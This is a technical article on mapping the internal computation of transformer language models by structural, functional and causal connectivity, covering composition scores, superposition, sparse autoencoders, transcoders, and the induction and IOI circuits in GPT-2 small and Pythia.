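# Structural, functional and causal maps for locating computation in trained neural networks

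## Transformer components and three kinds of connection between them

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, gives a score to every token that might come next. Developers choose an architecture, fill it with random numbers called weights, and run a training process that adjusts the weights until the predictions are good. No programmer writes the rules that produce those predictions. Anyone with the finished file can read every weight, but it is much harder to find out what the weights do together.

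Locating a computation in such a network means identifying which parts carry out a behaviour, and through which connections. The architecture diagram is little help because all the layers have the same form, so it doesn't distinguish the parts that match a pronoun to a name from the parts that close a bracket. Every part can also pass information to every part in a later layer, which puts an arrow between nearly every pair. Networks with the same diagram can also differ greatly inside. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has the same number and size of layers as the later Pythia-160M, but when Li, Han and colleagues (2026) mapped the connections inside both in *Transformer Connectomics*, the maps looked very different.

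So researchers work from the trained network itself, and they have three things to go on: its weights, its activity on data, and what happens when they tamper with one of its parts. (Finding the part is not yet explaining it. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, complain that many studies stop at a component with a causal effect on some behaviour and never specify what operation the component performs.)

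### The residual stream, attention heads and MLPs

Take a single token position. The model looks up a vector for the token there, its embedding, which in GPT-2 small is a list of 768 numbers. Each component then adds a vector of its own, where a component is any part that a map treats as one node. The running total is the residual stream. After $n$ components have written their outputs $c_1, \dots, c_n$ to it, the stream holds

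$$x_n = x_0 + c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n$$

with $x_0$ the embedding. At the end, one last matrix turns the total into a score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits.

A good deal follows from this being a plain sum, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out. One can ask what each component contributed separately. Whatever a component adds stays in the stream unless a later one writes the negative of it. One can also multiply the matrix with which one layer writes by the matrix with which a later layer reads. The product, a virtual weight, is the direct linear effect of the earlier layer on the later one, however many layers lie between them. The individual coordinates of the stream, on the other hand, mean nothing in particular: rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and the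 model behaves exactly as before. (All this sets aside layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each read. Apart from a scale factor that varies with the input, one can fold it into the neighbouring weights.)

Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. GPT-2 small has 12 in each of its 12 layers. A head at position $i$ compares the stream there with the stream at each position $j$ up to and including $i$, turns the comparisons into attention weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to 1, and adds a mixture of what it finds:

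$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(x_i^T W_Q^T W_K\, x_j\right), \qquad h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The formula leaves out a constant divisor. A head is usually described as forming a query at $i$ and keys and values at every $j$, then taking the dot product of the query with each key. Its four weight matrices act only in pairs. The QK matrix, $W_Q^T W_K$, determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix, $W_O W_V$, determines what it writes once it attends there. Each is 768 by 768 in GPT-2 small but has rank 64 at most, so a head reads from and writes to small subspaces of the stream, and two heads can easily have no effect on each other. When an earlier head does affect a later one, it changes the later head's queries, keys or values. Researchers measure the strength of each route with a composition score, which they compute from the weights alone.

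In each layer, an MLP (multilayer perceptron) follows the heads and works on every position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), multiplies a fixed output vector by the result, and adds the product to the stream. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. One MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, 100 times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions to carry their output.

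### Superposition and learned features

Single neurons often make poor nodes for a map, even though they seem like the natural choice. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A researcher who finds an edge leading to that neuron learns very little about what passes along it.

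One likely cause is superposition, the storing of more features than there are dimensions, in directions that overlap slightly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced it on purpose. They trained tiny networks to squeeze a list of features $x$ into fewer dimensions and then recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

With five features, two dimensions, and all the features active all the time, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was active only rarely, the network stored all five, spaced around a circle like the points of a pentagon. Neighbours on that circle are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also adds cos 72°, or about 0.31, to each neighbour's value, an effect called interference. A negative bias $b$ followed by the ReLU sets small values to zero,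 and features that are rarely active are seldom active at the same time. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions. The paper described it as very unclear how far the behaviour of such small networks carries over to large models.

Bricken and colleagues tried to train models whose neurons each respond to only one kind of context, going as far as allowing a single active neuron at a time. That rules out superposition, but the neurons still responded to mixtures of contexts, because mixing can reduce the loss. Suppose four equally common contexts are each followed by a different token, and the model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires for one context only, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the mixed neuron.

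They therefore left the model alone and trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on its activations. The autoencoder approximates each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions drawn from a long list:

$$x \approx b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\right)_i$$

Training the autoencoder minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the $f_i$, which pushes most of them to zero on any given input. Each direction $d_i$ is a learned feature, which researchers hope stands for one concept. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, and examined one set of 4,096 features closely. A transcoder has much the same form but learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so its features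 can stand in for the layer's computation, while an autoencoder's features only redescribe the layer's activity.

Learned features often make better nodes than neurons, but finding them requires a second round of training, in which researchers choose settings such as the number of features. The features reconstruct the model's activations only approximately. As of 2023, Bricken and colleagues had found no single satisfactory measure of whether an autoencoder was working, and they took no position on whether models are really composed of features or features are just a convenient description. These limitations and open questions apply to any map that uses learned features as nodes.

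### Structural, functional and causal maps

A map needs edges as well as nodes, so it needs a rule for when two nodes count as connected. Neuroscientists have three such rules, which Sporns (2007) describes in *Brain connectivity*, crediting a 1994 paper by Karl Friston. Structural connectivity is the physical wiring, which consists of synapses between neurons and fibre tracts between regions. Functional connectivity is any statistical dependence between the activity of two units. It has no direction, and two regions can show it without a direct link between them. Effective connectivity is the directed effect of one unit on another.

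The terms "functional" and "effective" connectivity came from studies that recorded several cells at once, in work by Aertsen and colleagues that McIntosh (2010) dates to 1987. Brain imaging researchers adopted them later. In *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling*, Friston, Moran and Seth (2013) trace the idea of effective connectivity back to Gerstein and Perkel's analyses of such recordings in the 1960s. Effective connectivity originally meant the simplest circuit diagram that would account for the recorded responses.

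Neuroscientists distinguish the three kinds of connection because they do not always match. *Tractography-based priors for dynamic causal models* states that anatomy "constrains but does not determine" effective connectivity. *Is functional brain connectivity atypical in autism?*, a review of electrical and magnetic brain recordings, notes that researchers often use "connectivity" for any of the three, although different measures can agree surprisingly little.

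Each has a counterpart in a transformer.

A structural map takes its edges from the weights alone. This gives it a large advantage over the structural maps of neuroscience, because all the weights can be read directly, whereas Sporns notes that only invasive tracing can demonstrate a direct connection between brain cells. It is less useful in being dense. Sporns describes the brain's structural graph as sparse, but multiplying out a transformer's matrices gives almost every earlier component some virtual weight onto almost every later one. The edges do at least all run forward through the layers, while connections in the brain are largely reciprocal.

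The edges in a functional map represent statistical dependence between components' activity on a set of inputs, so a different set could give a different map. Li and colleagues ran models on a fixed sample of varied text, as a stand-in for scanning a person at rest. They recorded the size of each head's output at each token and correlated these sizes between heads.

To build a causal map, the counterpart of effective connectivity, researchers remove or replace a component's activity, run the model again, and score the component or edge by what changes. The two fields differ most in practice in how they do this. Neuroscientists often have to infer effective connectivity from recordings, by fitting a model of the hidden causes or analyzing the time series in other ways. They can perturb a brain, for instance with magnetic pulses, but only coarsely. In a transformer, researchers can set any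 activation to any value and rerun the same input.

The analogy with neuroscience concerns method and does not imply that transformers resemble brains. Li and colleagues, who call it "methodological only", built structural and functional maps of attention heads and left effective connectivity to future work. Neuroscience also gives reason for caution about what such maps can explain. Large projects to chart the brain's wiring raised the expectation that a detailed enough chart would lead to explanations of thought. Vilas and colleagues argue that such explanations mostly did not follow, partly because parts of the brain rarely match mental functions one to one.

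### A network of four parts

A very small network shows how the three maps can disagree without any of them being mistaken. The input $x$ is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the parts are

$$A = x, \quad B = x, \quad C = 1 \cdot A + 0 \cdot B, \quad D = \max(0,\ 5A - 10)$$

| Pair | Weight | Correlation | Effect of setting the first part to 0 when x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 1 | 1 | C falls from 1 to 0 |
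| B and C | 0 | 1 | none |
| A and D | 5 | undefined, as D never varies | none |
| A and B | none | 1 | none |

A→D has the largest weight, five times that of A→C. But D is inactive for both inputs, because $5A - 10$ is −10 for one and −5 for the other, and the maximum of either value and zero is zero. The weight still describes how A could affect D, since D would become active if some other input drove A above 2.

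Grouped by activity, A, B and C are perfectly linked and D is left out. This grouping is also accurate, and it is useful for predicting C, since B predicts C exactly as well as A does. But B and C vary together only because $x$ drives both, and it drives C through A.

Intervention shows one edge, A→C, because removing A stops C and removing B has no effect. This result also holds only for the inputs tested. When $x$ is 0, setting A to zero changes nothing, so an experiment using only that input would reveal no edges.

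In this network, one could have identified A→C without intervening, because it is the only pair with both a nonzero weight and a correlation. This is harder in real transformers, because hardly any virtual weight is exactly zero, and heads in the same layer all read the same stream, which by itself makes their activity correlate.

### Two test behaviours: induction and IOI

Induction means continuing a repeated pattern: after a sequence containing [A][B], a second [A] makes [B] more likely. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a model using induction predicts "sat". In 2021, Elhage and colleagues worked out how two heads do this in two-layer transformers without MLPs. At the position of "sat", a head in the earlier layer copies in the information that the previous token was "cat". At the second "cat", a head in the later layer, called the induction head, forms a query that matches keys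 encoding "cat" as the previous token. It therefore attends to "sat", and its OV matrix raises the logit of "sat". The earlier head's output changes the induction head's keys, so a map can show a specific edge between the two heads. One-layer models do not develop induction heads.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour, not its weights. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and its output must raise the logit of that attended token. Random tokens make the test strict because knowing which words usually follow others doesn't help.

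Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task of completing a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, here "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, chose it because a simple procedure solves it: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one left. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, and a gap of that size means odds of about 35 to 1 in its favor.

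Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit, a subgraph of components and edges that carries out one behaviour. Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes that include induction heads. It has since become a standard reference for checking other maps, but it is not a neutral one. Wang and colleagues found it by swapping activations between prompts, so a structural or functional map that recovers it matches the result of a causal experiment. The circuit also failed the hardest test they set for it, so where another map differs from it, the error may be in the circuit.

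## What the weights show about which heads and neurons can communicate

A later component picks up what an earlier one added to the residual stream only if it reads from some of the directions the earlier one wrote to. The weights fix both sets of directions, so we can compute how well they align for every pair of components without running the model. Elhage and colleagues proposed such a score for pairs of heads in 2021 and applied it to small models without MLPs. For full language models, the scores have been easy to compute but much harder to interpret.

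### Three routes from one head to another

Take an earlier head, the writer $w$, and a later head, the reader $r$. At position $i$ the writer adds $W_{OV}^w u_i$ to the stream, where $u_i$ is the attention-weighted average of the vectors it attended to. Call the rest of the stream $\bar{x}_i$. The reader's score for attending from $i$ to $j$, before the softmax, then splits into four terms:

$$\begin{aligned} x_i^T W_{QK}^r x_j = {} & \bar{x}_i^T W_{QK}^r\, \bar{x}_j + \bar{x}_i^T \left(W_{QK}^r W_{OV}^w\right) u_j \\ & + u_i^T \left(W_{QK}^{r\,T} W_{OV}^w\right)^T \bar{x}_j + u_i^T \left(W_{OV}^{w\,T} W_{QK}^r W_{OV}^w\right) u_j \end{aligned}$$

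The product $W_{QK}^r W_{OV}^w$ carries the writer's output into the reader's keys (K-composition), and $W_{QK}^{r\,T} W_{OV}^w$ carries it into the reader's queries (Q-composition). The final term has the writer's output on both the query and key sides. Wang (2026) proved in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* that this term's normalised size never exceeds the K or the Q score, so it needs no score of its own. (This is a different Wang from the first author of the IOI study.) The remaining route, V-composition, affects what the reader writes, not where it attends. The reader applies its OV matrix to everything it attends to, including the writer's output, so the product is $W_{OV}^r W_{OV}^w$.

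Together, the two test behaviours use all three. In induction, the previous-token head acts on the induction head's keys. In IOI, duplicate-token heads detect that a name has occurred before and pass this on through the values of the inhibition heads. Name-mover heads copy a name to the output, and the inhibition heads change their queries so that they attend less to the repeated name.

### The coupling coefficient

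Each route now has a matrix product, and the size of that product, relative to the size of its factors, gives a score. Write $W$ for the matrix with which a component writes and $R$ for the matrix with which a later one reads. Wang's coupling coefficient is

$$C = \frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. $R$ is $W_{QK}^r$ for keys, its transpose for queries and $W_{OV}^r$ for values. For two heads, $C$ is exactly the composition score of Elhage and colleagues.

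Singular value decomposition (SVD) makes the number easier to read. It splits any matrix into input directions at right angles to one another, matching output directions, and a gain for each pair, called a singular value. Let $p_k$ be the share of the reader's total squared gain that belongs to its $k$-th input direction, $q_l$ the writer's share for its $l$-th output direction, and $\theta_{kl}$ the angle between the two. Then

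$$C^2 = \sum_{k,l} p_k\, q_l \cos^2\theta_{kl}$$

Since the shares on each side sum to 1, $C^2$ is a weighted average of squared cosines.

Suppose a reader and a writer use the same two directions, with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 for the reader and 0.8 and 0.2 for the writer. If their strong directions coincide, $C^2 = 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$. If the writer's strong direction is the reader's weak one, $C^2 = 0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.26$. The two values differ only because of the gains, since the subspaces are identical in both cases.

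The same formula gives the chance level. If one side is rotated at random, each squared cosine has an expected value of $1/d$, where $d$ is the width of the stream, because the squares of a unit vector's $d$ coordinates sum to 1 and have equal expectations. Their average therefore has the same expectation, whatever the gains. For GPT-2 small, with $d = 768$, this corresponds to $C = 1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$.

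Values near 1 are out of reach for most heads. $C$ equals 1 only when both matrices have a single direction and the two coincide. Two heads that shared all 64 of their directions perfectly, with equal gain on each, would have $C^2 = 1/64$ and a $C$ of 0.125. A score must therefore be judged against its own spread under random rotation, which Wang gives exactly. In terms of the gain shares it is

$$\text{Var}[C^2] = \frac{2}{(d-1)(d+2)} \left(\sum_k p_k^2 - \frac{1}{d}\right)\left(\sum_l q_l^2 - \frac{1}{d}\right)$$

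Subtracting $1/d$ from $C^2$ and dividing by the square root of this variance gives a z-score, the number of standard deviations from chance.

### From the formula to a real transformer

GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head, with three routes each. Multiplying two 768-by-768 matrices for every one is slow, and at the scale of Pythia-6.9B the combined matrices alone would take up 137 GB. Neither is necessary, because each of these matrices is a product of thin factors and the order of factors inside a trace can be cycled. For K-composition,

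$$\|W_{QK}^r W_{OV}^w\|_F^2 = \text{tr}\left(X^T g_Q\, X\, g_V\right), \qquad X = W_K^r W_O^w$$

with $g_Q = W_Q^r W_Q^{r\,T}$ and $g_V = W_V^w W_V^{w\,T}$. All four factors are 64 by 64 in GPT-2 small. The result is exact, and it cuts the cost per pair by a factor of 144 there and 1,024 in Pythia-6.9B. Li and colleagues use the same identity, although they leave out the division by $\|R\|_F\|W\|_F$, so in their structural map a head with large weights has strong edges to almost everything.

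Layer normalisation comes between the stream and each read. It subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant $\gamma$ and adds another constant. All of this except $\sigma(x)$ is the same for every input, so one can fold it into the reading matrix by replacing $W$ with $W\,\text{diag}(\gamma)(I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^T)$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The remaining factor $1/\sigma(x)$ scales everything a reader receives at a position equally. It cannot change the ranking of writers into one reader, but it makes the strength of longer paths uncertain at every step. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, found that composition scores in GPT-2 small changed substantially when they simplified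 the weights in ways that, like folding, leave the model's output unchanged. Two published sets of scores for the same model may therefore disagree only because the weights were simplified differently.

Rotary position embeddings are a bigger problem. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the stream at the start, but Pythia and many later models instead rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. The score becomes $x_i^T W_Q^T R_{i-j} W_K\, x_j$, with a different rotation $R_{i-j}$ for each distance, so there is no longer a single QK matrix. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) concludes that Q and K scores cannot be computed cleanly for such models. Wang reports them for three Pythia models using a QK matrix without the rotation, which is correct only when the query and key are at the same position. Leaving out the rotation has a limited effect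 because it acts after $W_K$ has reduced the stream to the few dimensions that the head reads. The head therefore reads its keys from the same subspace at every distance, and only the gains within that subspace change. Still, the Q and K figures for Pythia deserve less weight than the V figures.

Grouped-query attention saves memory by making heads share key and value weights. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 query heads per layer but only 8 sets of key and value matrices, so each set serves four heads. Li and colleagues compared the lists of incoming connection strengths for heads in the same group and found them nearly identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.997 for keys and 0.995 for values. A map of such a model therefore contains blocks of near-duplicate edges that come from the architecture, not from learning. Each head has its own query matrix, but query-side similarity was still slightly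 higher within groups (0.981) than between them (0.958).

$C$ is easiest to calculate between neurons. Each neuron reads along one direction and writes along one direction, so $C$ reduces to the absolute cosine of the angle between the writer's output vector and the reader's input vector. The only difficulty is the number of ordered pairs, about 623 million in GPT-2 small.

### Choosing which pairs count as edges

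Trained weights are not expected to look random. In GPT-2 small, 47% of head pairs, averaged over the three routes, score at least two standard deviations above the natural baseline of random rotation. A graph with nearly half of all possible edges would be useless, so Wang selects edges by comparing the scores with an empirical null distribution fitted to the scores themselves.

The procedure groups candidates by route and by the number of layers between writer and reader, which gives 33 groups in GPT-2 small. Within each group it takes the median score and a robust estimate of the spread:

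$$z_e = \frac{C_e - \text{median}}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a score from the median, and the constant makes it match the standard deviation of a bell curve. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for testing many candidates at once, then sets the cut-off so that at most 5% of the selected edges should be false. In GPT-2 small, this keeps 1,051 of 28,512 candidates. Using an ordinary mean and standard deviation instead removes 61% of those edges, because the highest scores inflate the standard deviation.

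The method assumes that real channels are rare within each group, so it treats the typical pair as unconnected. An edge in this map is a pair that is unusual among trained pairs of its kind. If most pairs of some kind communicated moderately, the method would treat that communication as background. The 5% applies to chance departures from this background and does not imply that the model uses the other 95%.

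### A census of seven models

Wang mapped GPT-2 small, medium and large, GPT-Neo-125M, and Pythia at 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. The maps include heads, neurons, and the matrices that embed tokens and convert the final residual stream into logits. Mapping GPT-2 small took 15 seconds on one consumer graphics card, and mapping Pythia-6.9B took 11 minutes. The table gives the percentages of head pairs that are at least two standard deviations above and below the random-rotation baseline.

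| Model | K: above / below | Q: above / below | V: above / below |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 55 / 34 | 61 / 27 | 25 / 65 |
| GPT-2 medium | 54 / 28 | 62 / 20 | 25 / 58 |
| GPT-2 large | 63 / 23 | 70 / 15 | 32 / 51 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 40 / 39 | 48 / 33 | 24 / 57 |
| Pythia-160M | 50 / 27 | 65 / 16 | 21 / 63 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 55 / 14 | 52 / 12 | 27 / 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84 / 4 | 50 / 10 | 31 / 50 |

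Averaged over the three routes, 70% to 89% of head pairs, depending on the model, are far above or far below chance. Wang calls the pairs below chance "avoidant", because the reader's directions are closer to a right angle with the writer's than random directions would be. In every model, the V route has the most avoidant pairs. This fits Elhage and colleagues' earlier finding that V-composition was rare in their small models, but why training would push these directions apart is an open question.

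These percentages measure how confidently one can rule out chance, but they are a poor guide to how strong the coupling is. In one of Wang's examples, a pair in GPT-2 small has a z-score of 15.7, while perfectly orthogonal directions would have scored −36. Those figures imply that the pair's $C^2$ is about 44% above chance, so its $C$ is roughly 0.043, compared with 0.036 by chance. With 64 directions on each side, random overlaps average out so well that even slight alignment is easy to detect. Trained components may also favour some of the same directions for general reasons, and that alone would move many pairs away from the baseline, even if no particular heads were passing messages to each other.

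The selected edges in GPT-2 small tend to be long. The median edge spans five layers, compared with four for all eligible pairs, and the share of pairs with an edge rises from about 6% for adjacent layers to 12.5% for the first and last. Wang used the Louvain algorithm to group the heads into communities, which are sets of nodes with more connections among themselves than to the rest of the graph. It found five communities of 19 to 38 heads each and left out 11 poorly connected heads. Each community spans at least eight of the twelve layers. The division is fairly stable, since nine of ten runs with different random seeds gave five communities and the other gave six. But it is not sharp, because modularity, which measures how far connections stay inside communities beyond what chance would give, was only 0.28.

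One community of 30 heads contains all five heads that behavioural tests had identified as induction heads, and two of the three name-mover heads from the IOI circuit. Five heads placed at random would all land in the same community about once in 440 tries. Head 4.11 (layer 4, head 11, counting from zero), which attends to the previous token, has the highest K-composition score into each of the five induction heads. This is strong evidence that the induction circuit's main connection can be seen in the weights, and Wang later tested the community by ablating it. The map alone could not have identified the circuit, though, because the scores don't show which heads are induction heads.

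Nearly all pairs of neurons have cosines in the range expected by chance, but a few have much larger ones. GPT-2 small has 140,927 pairs with an absolute cosine above 0.2, whereas random directions would produce about 14. Wang calls pairs at 0.5 or above "wires". GPT-2 small has 2,066 of them, about three per million pairs, whereas chance predicts none. The other models have between 376 and 6,001. Neurons seem to contribute little to induction heads by this measure, since four of the five induction heads in GPT-2 small are among the three heads in their layer with the weakest input from neurons.

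Pythia's developers published copies of the models saved during training, so the census can also show when the alignment arises. In a freshly initialised Pythia-160M, 2–3% of pairs are beyond two standard deviations on each side, as chance predicts. By step 1,000 of 143,000, 61% of K pairs and 73% of Q pairs are above chance and none is below. Pairs below chance appear later, reaching 17% on the K route by step 4,000 and 27% by the end. Wang dates their appearance to between steps 1,000 and 4,000, although 7% of V pairs were already below chance at step 1,000, a share that later rose to 63%. The same order is clearer in the larger Pythia-2.8B, where the share of V pairs below chance is zero at step 1,000, 9% at step 4,000 and 50% at the end.

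### Splitting heads into single directions

Merullo and colleagues, however, had found raw composition scores to be mostly noise. Pairs of heads that the IOI study had shown to interact in GPT-2 small did not reliably score higher than pairs picked at random.

They then used SVD to split each head's matrix into 64 pieces, each with one input direction, one output direction and a gain, and scored each piece separately. This made the connections visible. One piece of inhibition head 8.6 had a score with name-mover head 9.9 that was five standard deviations above the average for 8.6's pieces. The other inhibition heads showed the same pattern. Duplicate-token head 3.0 connected to the inhibition heads through two pieces.

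The weighted-average formula shows how a whole-head score can hide such a channel. If $C_l$ is the score of the writer's $l$-th piece, then

$$C^2 = \sum_l q_l\, C_l^2$$

Suppose one of a head's 64 pieces has a $C_l^2$ twenty times the chance level, the other 63 are at chance, and all have equal gain. The head's overall $C^2$ is then $(63 + 20)/64$, or 1.3 times chance. This is highly significant against random rotation but unremarkable among trained heads, where departures of this size are common.

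Merullo and colleagues took a single piece of inhibition head 7.9 and compared the scores between it and every earlier and later head, and most of the IOI circuit stood out. They describe this as finding almost the full circuit without running the model. They did not run it for the search itself, but they knew from earlier causal experiments which piece to start from, and they judged by eye which heads stood out.

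Editing the channels also changed the model's behavior. Deleting the highest-scoring piece from an inhibition head generally reduced the name mover's preference for the right name by 7–14%, although head 7.3 was an exception. Replacing a head's whole output with a multiple of one piece's output direction could switch the name mover's attention from one name to the other, depending on the multiple. The signal specified whether to suppress the first or second name and carried no information about the names themselves.

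The method also suggested a connection that the IOI study had not reported. One piece of head 8.3 had a higher score with name mover 9.9 than any piece of any other head. Merullo and colleagues found that head 8.3 attends to words that could plausibly come next. Given a verb such as "eating", it put about 35% of its attention on an earlier noun that suited the verb and about 5% on one that did not. The high score was a useful hint about where to look, but it did not correspond to a strong effect: when they pushed the stream along that piece's direction, the name mover's attention to the word in question rose only from 9% to 12% on average, and inconsistently.

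Splitting did not always help. No piece stood out for K-composition between head 4.11 and induction head 5.5, although Wang's whole-matrix scores rank this kind of connection highest. The two results are compatible if the key signal occupies many directions, which the whole-matrix score adds up, while the query signal in IOI occupies only one and gets lost in the sum. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

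### Leaving out the gains: the projection kernel

Yamagiwa and colleagues blame the noise on the gains. When they broke down the highest composition scores in GPT-2 small, they found that for most pairs a few dozen of the 4,096 combinations of directions accounted for most of the total. Such a score can show that two heads share a few dominant directions while revealing little about the rest. Their alternative, the projection kernel, compares only the subspaces. Let the columns of $U$ be an orthonormal basis (perpendicular vectors of length 1) for the space the writer's output matrix spans, and $U'$ the same for the reader's query, key or value matrix. Then

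$$PK = \|U^T U'\|_F^2 = \sum_{k,l} \cos^2\theta_{kl}$$

For heads with 64 dimensions, the score runs from 0 to 64. For random subspaces of GPT-2 small's stream, it averages $64^2/768$, or about 5.3. In the example with two shared directions, both pairings would score the maximum of 2, though their values of $C^2$ were 0.74 and 0.26.

Discarding the gains means that the size of the weights no longer matters. It also avoids the problem with rotary embeddings, because the kernel uses the query or key matrix alone, and rotating that matrix's output does not change the subspace it reads from. The disadvantage is that a direction the head barely uses counts as much as its main one. Wang gives the example of a key direction that no query ever matches. Its gain is near zero and it has no effect on attention, so it adds almost nothing to $C$, but it counts fully in the projection kernel.

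Across all head pairs in GPT-2 small, the two scores mostly agree, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% by either score, the correlation falls to between −0.25 and 0.19. Maps usually show only the top pairs, so the choice of score largely determines which pairs appear.

To compare the two scores, Yamagiwa and colleagues labelled 36 of the 144 heads with classes from the IOI study, ranked pairs by each score, and measured how well the rankings picked out labelled heads. On a scale where 1 is perfect and a random ranking would get roughly 0.25, the projection kernel averaged 0.40 and the composition score 0.27. The kernel also scored higher in BLOOM-560M (0.27 to 0.14) and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct (0.25 to 0.19). On the V route in GPT-2 small, it scored 0.29, lower than two general-purpose similarity measures, which scored 0.41 and 0.43. The test rewards edges that touch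 labelled heads, whether or not the two heads interact. Some interactions that the IOI study established, such as the effect of induction heads on inhibition heads, had low kernel scores and were missing even from a diagram of the top 30 edges per route.

The kernel led to one new observation, that head 4.7 in GPT-2 small is a hub. It reads from directions that many earlier heads write in, and writes in directions that many later heads read. In this head, each token position attends almost entirely to itself. It is unclear whether the head does anything useful there, because the information at that position would remain in the residual stream without it.

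### Permitted channels and used channels

All these scores describe what could pass between two components. The squared Frobenius norm $\|A\|_F^2$ is the average squared length of $Ax$ when the inputs $x$ are spread evenly over all directions. So $C$ measures how much of a writer's output would reach a reader if the writer's inputs were spread this way. Yamagiwa and colleagues point out that real activations are far from even. On ordinary text, a strong channel may therefore carry nothing because its input direction is never active, and a weak one may carry a large signal.

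The relevant part of a channel also changes from one input to the next. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, split the QK matrices of GPT-2 small into single directions, as Merullo and colleagues had done, but measured how much each direction contributed to attention scores on IOI sentences. Usually 20 or fewer of a head's 64 directions accounted for a score, and often only two or three did. These directions varied with the input, so no fixed weighting, whether by gain or equal, can be right for every sentence.

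Nonlinear steps also limit what the weights can show. Q- and K-composition can raise an attention score, but the softmax compares that score with those of all other positions, so a large increase has little effect if another position's score is still much higher. A head's coupling to a neuron shows how far the head can move the neuron's input, but not whether the input ever reaches the level that activates the neuron. The problem grows when edges are chained into longer paths, because multiplying matrices across a neuron ignores its nonlinear function. The connection scores also have no sign, so a connection that suppresses a later component looks the same as one that excites it. They contain no token positions either, so the high score between head 4.11 and the induction heads does not show that head 4.11 attends to the previous token, which is what makes the connection useful for induction.

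## What the weights between learned features show

Wang's "wires" between neurons are hard to interpret because the neurons they connect may each respond to several unrelated kinds of text. Researchers have therefore built maps that use learned features as nodes instead. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) trained transcoders on a small 18-layer transformer and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their features scored well above neurons on automated ratings of interpretability, even when the comparison ignored weak neuron activity.

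Using learned features instead of neurons as nodes can change less than it seems to. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder features are effectively single neurons. It also describes exceptions, such as two features for the word "red" whose write vectors are close to combinations of four neurons' output vectors.

### Virtual weights and interference

A transcoder feature $s$ has a read vector $e_s$ and a write vector $d_s$. It takes the dot product of $e_s$ with the residual stream and, if the result is high enough, becomes active at some strength $a_s$ and adds $a_s d_s$ to the stream. A feature $t$ in a later layer takes the dot product of its own read vector with the whole stream, which now includes that addition. The part of $t$'s input that comes directly from $s$ is therefore

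$$e_t \cdot (a_s d_s) = a_s V_{st}, \qquad V_{st} = e_t \cdot d_s$$

Here $V_{st}$ is the virtual weight from $s$ to $t$, and it is the same for every input. Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, whose features write to the MLP outputs of several layers, so their $d_s$ is the sum of $s$'s write vectors for the layers between $s$ and $t$. $V_{st}$ covers only the direct path from $s$ to $t$, but attention heads can also carry $s$'s output to other positions, and other features can pass on its effects.

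Superposition puts nonzero virtual weights between unrelated features. Suppose each of $n$ features must pass its value to one counterpart in a later layer with a weight of 1, and every other weight should be 0. The ideal weight matrix is the $n \times n$ identity, which has rank $n$. But all the weights pass through a stream of width $d < n$, so the actual matrix has rank at most $d$. In any such matrix with ones on its diagonal, the squared entries sum to at least $n^2/d$. The intended weights contribute only $n$ to that sum, so the rest must come from weights between unrelated features.

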